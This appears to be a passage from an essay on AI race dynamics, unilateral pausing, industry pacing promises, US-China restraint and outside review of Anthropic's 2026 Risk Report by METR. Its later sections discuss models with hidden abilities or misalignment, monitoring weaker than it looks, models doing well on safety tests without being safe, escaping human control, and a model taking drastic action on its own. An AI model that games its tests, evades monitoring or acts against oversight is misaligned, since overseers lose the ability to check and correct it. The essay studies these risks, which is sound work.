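Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled the race in *Racing to the precipice* (2016). Each team has a capability, drawn at random between zero and some maximum, and chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus $s$. The team with the highest score builds the system, which causes a disaster with probability $1-s$. If there is a disaster, every team gets 0. Otherwise the winner gets 1 and the others get $1-e$, where $e$ measures enmity. When $e=1$, a team regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster, and when $e=0$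 it doesn't mind who wins.

Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by $\Delta$. If the leader chooses safety $s$, the runner-up can win only by going below $s-\Delta$. Winning that way is worth almost $s-\Delta$ to it, while losing is worth $(1-e)s$. It will therefore overtake if $s-\Delta>(1-e)s$, and the leader can stay in front only if

$$s\le\frac{\Delta}{e}$$

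With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and accepts a 70% chance of disaster. Everyone, including the leader, knows this figure. If enmity were 0.5, the same lead would let the leader choose a safety level of 0.6 and cut the chance of disaster to 40%.

The model gives these chances of disaster when enmity is 1 and the maximum capability is 2:

| What each team knows | 2 teams | 5 teams | 10 teams |
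|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% | 80% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% | 82% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 82% |

More teams usually mean more danger, because the leader's margin over the runner-up tends to shrink. When enmity is low, however, adding teams can reduce the danger. If $e$ is 0.1 and each team knows only its own capability, the chance of disaster is 10% with two teams and 3% with five. This is because the best of five teams is likely to be stronger than the best of two, and a strong team has less need to skimp on safety.

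Knowledge about rivals can also be harmful. Two teams that don't know who is ahead both take full safety precautions here, because cutting them a little would hardly improve their chances of winning. Once they can see that the gap between them is narrow, they cut most of their precautions to try to win.

The remedies for a race therefore differ from those for the curse:

| Measure | Effect on mistaken optimism | Effect on a race |
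|---|---|---|
| Share evidence of danger | Helps | Does little, since the racers already know |
| Publish who is ahead | Does little | Can make it more dangerous |
| Promise rivals a share of the gains | Does little | Helps by lowering enmity |
| Reduce the number of developers | Helps | Usually helps |
| Limit every developer and verify it | Helps | Helps |

The model assumes that the race has one finishing line and that once the winner has built a safe system, nobody else can cause a disaster. Real developers release one system after another, and a safe system from one of them may not protect anyone from the next. The model's omission of this was central to a dispute in the autumn of 2026.

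### Stopping alone

Since the most advanced developer sets the level of danger, a developer in fifth place does not directly reduce the danger by stopping. The leader can reduce it by stopping, but only until another developer catches up. If the runner-up is four months behind and keeps working at the same speed, the leader's stop delays a dangerous system by four months. The delay is longer if the runner-up has been copying the leader's methods and must now find its own.

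Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argued against unilateral stopping in *Against SURA*, around the start of November. SURA stands for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". According to Alexander's definition, quoted in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026), SURA's supporters believe that a company worried about controlling AI must stop regardless of what its rivals do, that worried employees should resign even if they work on safety, and that a worried country should restrict AI even if others keep racing.

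Alexander would prefer a global pause, which he calls Plan A, but thinks it probably won't happen. He thinks much of humanity's chance of survival lies in preparing for a world without one, and his Plan C is for that world. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, summarises Plan C in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). Under the plan, the companies that take safety most seriously race to widen their lead. Just before AI becomes extremely dangerous, they pause together, use the lead to make one system safe, and release it at the last moment before the others catch up.

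Decker takes Alexander's side. He argues that delays and extra monitoring are expensive, so a company needs a lead to take them on, and that if the leaders paused now, the trailing companies would catch up and take bigger risks. In the race model, too, a larger lead $\Delta$ allows more safety. But the model takes each team's capability as given, so it cannot show whether a leader should speed up to widen its lead when doing so also brings the dangerous stage closer for everyone.

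A small calculation shows what the two sides need to believe. Suppose a careful leader has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if it goes on, and its careless rival has a 30% chance. Let $g$ be the probability that the leader's system, if it is safe, prevents the rival's from doing harm. If the leader goes on, the chance of a catastrophe is

$$0.10+0.90\,(1-g)\times0.30$$

If the leader stops, let $h$ be the probability that its example persuades the rival to stop too. The chance of a catastrophe is then $0.30\,(1-h)$. Stopping is safer when

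$$h>0.9\,g-0.23$$

If a safe system would certainly protect the world ($g = 1$), the leader should stop only if it has more than a 67% chance of persuading the rival. If $g$ is a half, a 22% chance is enough. If $g$ is below about a quarter, the leader should stop even if it persuades nobody, because going on just adds a second source of danger. Plan C therefore depends on the leader's system being able to restrain everyone else's, and people who find that prospect alarming have separate reasons to object to the plan.

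Buterin objects to relying on the belief that one is the careful leader, because anyone who thinks "we are the good guys" can use the same reasoning to race. In his view, Plan C therefore fails a test he says he learned from Alexander's earlier writing, which is to treat others in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. He considers Plan C functionally equivalent to the cruder argument that America must win, and he traces both to a shift in the San Francisco Bay Area's AI circles from building large coalitions to favouring small ones. He claims only medium confidence in all this.

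The calculation supports him. Suppose two developers each have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, but each believes its own chance is 10% and the other's is 30%. If $g$ is 1 and neither thinks it can probably persuade the other to stop, both will go on. In fact, if either stopped, the danger would be no greater, and any chance of persuading the other would reduce it. Both go on because each overrates its own safety, so what looks like a race is also a case of the unilateralist's curse.

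In a reply quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), Alexander repeats that his first choice is a mutual pause and his second is a pause among the companies most concerned about safety. He accepts that those companies might fail to agree. That narrows the dispute to what a worried company should do after bargaining has failed or before it has begun.

Mowshowitz thinks Alexander is right to plan for the failure of Plan A and calls this Alexander's strongest point. But he doubts that reasonable versions of stopping would hurt Plan C, and he thinks people who resign while raising the alarm do help bring about a pause. An employee who resigns has less direct effect than a company that stops, since someone else can usually take over the work, so the case for resigning depends mostly on who hears the warning. The case is weaker for someone who works on safety, because the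 replacement may be less careful.

The safety researcher Geoffrey Irving objects that Alexander attacks only the weakest version of the idea. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) proposes that one company stop its frontier training on its own terms, move the staff to safety work and products, and resume if no one follows. In the example above, suppose that $g$ is 1 and that losing time raises the leader's own risk from 10% to 15% if it resumes. A conditional pause is then worth trying if the chance of persuading the rival is above 33%, half the chance a permanent stop requires. A rival also gains less by ignoring a conditional pause, because the leader will resume training.

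Irving does not think such a pause would be easy to arrange. The company would have to promise to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals were doing and why, and companies seldom act on such evidence. It would help to announce a date in advance and say what would count as following. A pause could also leave less time for the most dangerous stage, because progress may partly catch up afterwards, according to *AI pause will likely backfire*, an earlier discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum.

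### What the companies promised in September

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement saying that every company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for pacing AI development.

In September several of their leaders went further. In *Pacing consensus*, Sloan (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who believed no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at full speed for much longer. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards. A few days later Amodei published his first essay on pacing. In *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, Gibson (2026) reports that the heads of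 other large AI companies had added their support.

Only the first of the three steps in Amodei's plan binds a company that acts alone. In that step, Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators lasting access like that of its employees. The second step is for companies in democracies to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, which he says will need government help because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. The third is an agreement with authoritarian governments, as far as one is possible and verifiable. He says that pacing doesn't mean halting training or technical progress, so a company could keep every promise in the plan and still race, though with slightly more care.

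A company can sometimes slow down without any agreement. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing down reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful actions, to improve safety after a series of incidents. But each company chose what to slow and for how long, and neither had to show that the danger had passed before speeding up again.

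On 29 September President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed an accord on "super intelligence" at the White House. Its main elements are internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It created no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*), though according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) the White House was considering giving it legal force. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

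| Step in Amodei's plan | Who has to agree | Progress by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators inside the company | The company | Under way at Anthropic |
| Shared standards and limits on speed | Companies in democracies, with government help | A voluntary accord on audits and oversight |
| An international agreement | Governments, including China's | Steps towards a US–China hotline for reporting incidents |

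The easiest step has made the most progress. In his November essay, Amodei welcomed the hotline and proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of the frontier. He says Anthropic has taken first steps towards following the framework voluntarily, and hopes to formalise them over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

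None of these promises includes a trigger that would make everyone stop at once. *Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, proposed one years ago. Under their scheme, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities pauses certain work, the other developers learn of it and pause too, and nobody resumes until adequate precautions are in place. This would deal with the race, because nobody would fall behind by pausing, and with the unilateralist's curse, because the decision would depend on the test rather than on the most optimistic developer's judgment. The scheme would fail if one capable developer refused to join.

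### Restraint between the United States and China

Any agreement among American AI companies would not bind Chinese ones. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both states. Whether they are right depends on how dangerous each state thinks frontier AI is.

Suppose two states each get 3 if both hold back. If one races alone and there is no disaster, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both race and there is no disaster, each gets 2. A disaster leaves both with 0, and its probability is 30% if one races and 50% if both do. If the other state is holding back, a state can expect only $0.7\times4=2.8$ from racing, so it should hold back too. But if the other state is already racing, joining in is worth 1.0 and holding back only 0.7. Mutual restraint and an all-out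 race are therefore both stable, and which one occurs depends on what each state expects of the other. Inspections matter even if neither government is tempted to cheat, because each needs to know that the other isn't racing.

The harder problem is that a government may underestimate the risk. If it puts the chance of a disaster from racing alone at 10%, it expects a payoff of 3.6 from doing so and will break the agreement. In this example, the agreement holds only if both governments put that chance above 25%. One government's false confidence is therefore enough to end an agreement that would have been good for both, and evidence that convinces American officials may not convince Chinese ones.

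In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed relying on threats instead. They think a state that saw a rival about to gain overwhelming power through AI would sabotage the project, with cyberattacks if possible and by bombing data centres if necessary. Knowing this, each side would hold back. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argue that the great powers are already in this position. To make it more stable, they suggest that states build data centres away from cities and spell out how they would escalate.

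Deterrence of this kind has an advantage over treaties because it does not need the least careful state to sign. But like the Soviet threat over the copper needles, it works only if the other side believes it. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, whereas an AI project may approach the dangerous point gradually, in buildings that look like any others, and the threat does nothing to stop a project that nobody has noticed. A state that suspects it will soon lose the ability to sabotage its rival also has a reason to strike early.

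The proposal also turns a best-shot bad into a spoiler case, because any state capable of the sabotage can block a project on its own judgement. If five states each have an independent 5% chance of mistaking a harmless project for a bid for dominance, the chance that at least one attacks it is 23%. Sharing evidence and allowing inspections would reduce such mistakes, but states that trusted each other enough to do so might be able to agree on limits directly.

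### What can correct a developer's optimism

A developer that overrates its own safety will not discover the error by relying on its own judgement. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely. This commitment is useful, but it depends on Anthropic's judgement, which may be wrong. A developer can improve its judgement somewhat by reasoning from the case in which its own choice decides the outcome, as the careful researcher does, but beyond that it needs someone outside to check it.

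Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is a good case because METR, a Berkeley non-profit that tests frontier AI models, has reviewed it. The report uses a chain of eight claims to argue that Anthropic's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims the company did not intend. The claims include that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment unknown to the company is very unlikely, and that the report's account of possible threats is sufficient. Anthropic also had Claude review the assessment, though that review is hardly independent. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the 186-page document, observes that the company had raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low".

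Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, gave METR's verdict on 20 October. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

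METR and Anthropic agreed on the rating but not on the reason for it. The reason matters more for the future, because good safeguards might carry over to the next model, while developers are working to overcome models' limited abilities.

METR was also not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. If the methods would often miss it, even a long and honest report can leave an outsider almost as uncertain as before. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the true risk is high, and the methods give a "low" result 90% of the time when the risk is low. If they would also give a "low" result 10% of the time when the risk is high, that result cuts the chance of high risk to under 3%. If they would do so 70% of the time, the chance falls only to 16%.

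Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they based it only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could veto publication, although it made no redactions and METR changed none of its conclusions. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that Anthropic later announced, on 15 October, that six METR staff were getting almost the same access to its tools and systems as its own risk team, and that it would have no veto over publication of their risk analysis.

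Anthropic had set a threshold meant to give early warning that AI was speeding up its own development, and in August it told the public that AI had not yet made its research twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that this claim was less certain in the private version, where a speed-up of more than a factor of two was described as plausible. Using the new access, METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought it plausible that the models had crossed the threshold. When a result is this close to a threshold, a company's judgement of whether it has been crossed may depend on what the company hopes to find.

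METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the reviewers found most informative, so the public could not check METR's reasoning. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. The remedies for the curse and for a race conflict here, because outsiders need the evidence to correct a developer's optimism, but rivals could use some of it to go faster.

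In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, written before the new arrangement began, Gyges (2026) answers flatly that it is not. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that it also has too few people, and no authority that Anthropic could not take back. The point about authority is the strongest, because a second signature protects a group only if the first signatory cannot go ahead without it. Six evaluators can say publicly that a company is too optimistic, which is worth something, but they cannot make it wait.

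More power for evaluators would not solve everything. Cotra argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that a model may simply have learned to do well on the tests companies report. If every developer hired METR and METR's methods missed something, every developer would make the same mistake. Using several evaluators with different methods would be safer, as would requiring each developer to state in advance what result would make it stop.

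Developers also ask their AI systems not to act alone. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 generally puts not undermining appropriate human oversight ahead of Claude's other aims for now. Its stated reason is that current models may be mistaken or have flawed values. OpenAI's Model Spec, revised in October, bases its models' conduct on faithfulness to human intent, within firm limits and under human oversight. The unilateralist's curse is a further reason for restraint, because each conversation gives a widely used model another chance to act. If a model wrongly saw a case for drastic action in one of every million conversations and acted on it, it would do so about ten times a day across ten million daily conversations. A model that always defers will sometimes hold back when acting alone would have been right, but these companies accept that drawback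 while nobody can reliably check the model's judgement.
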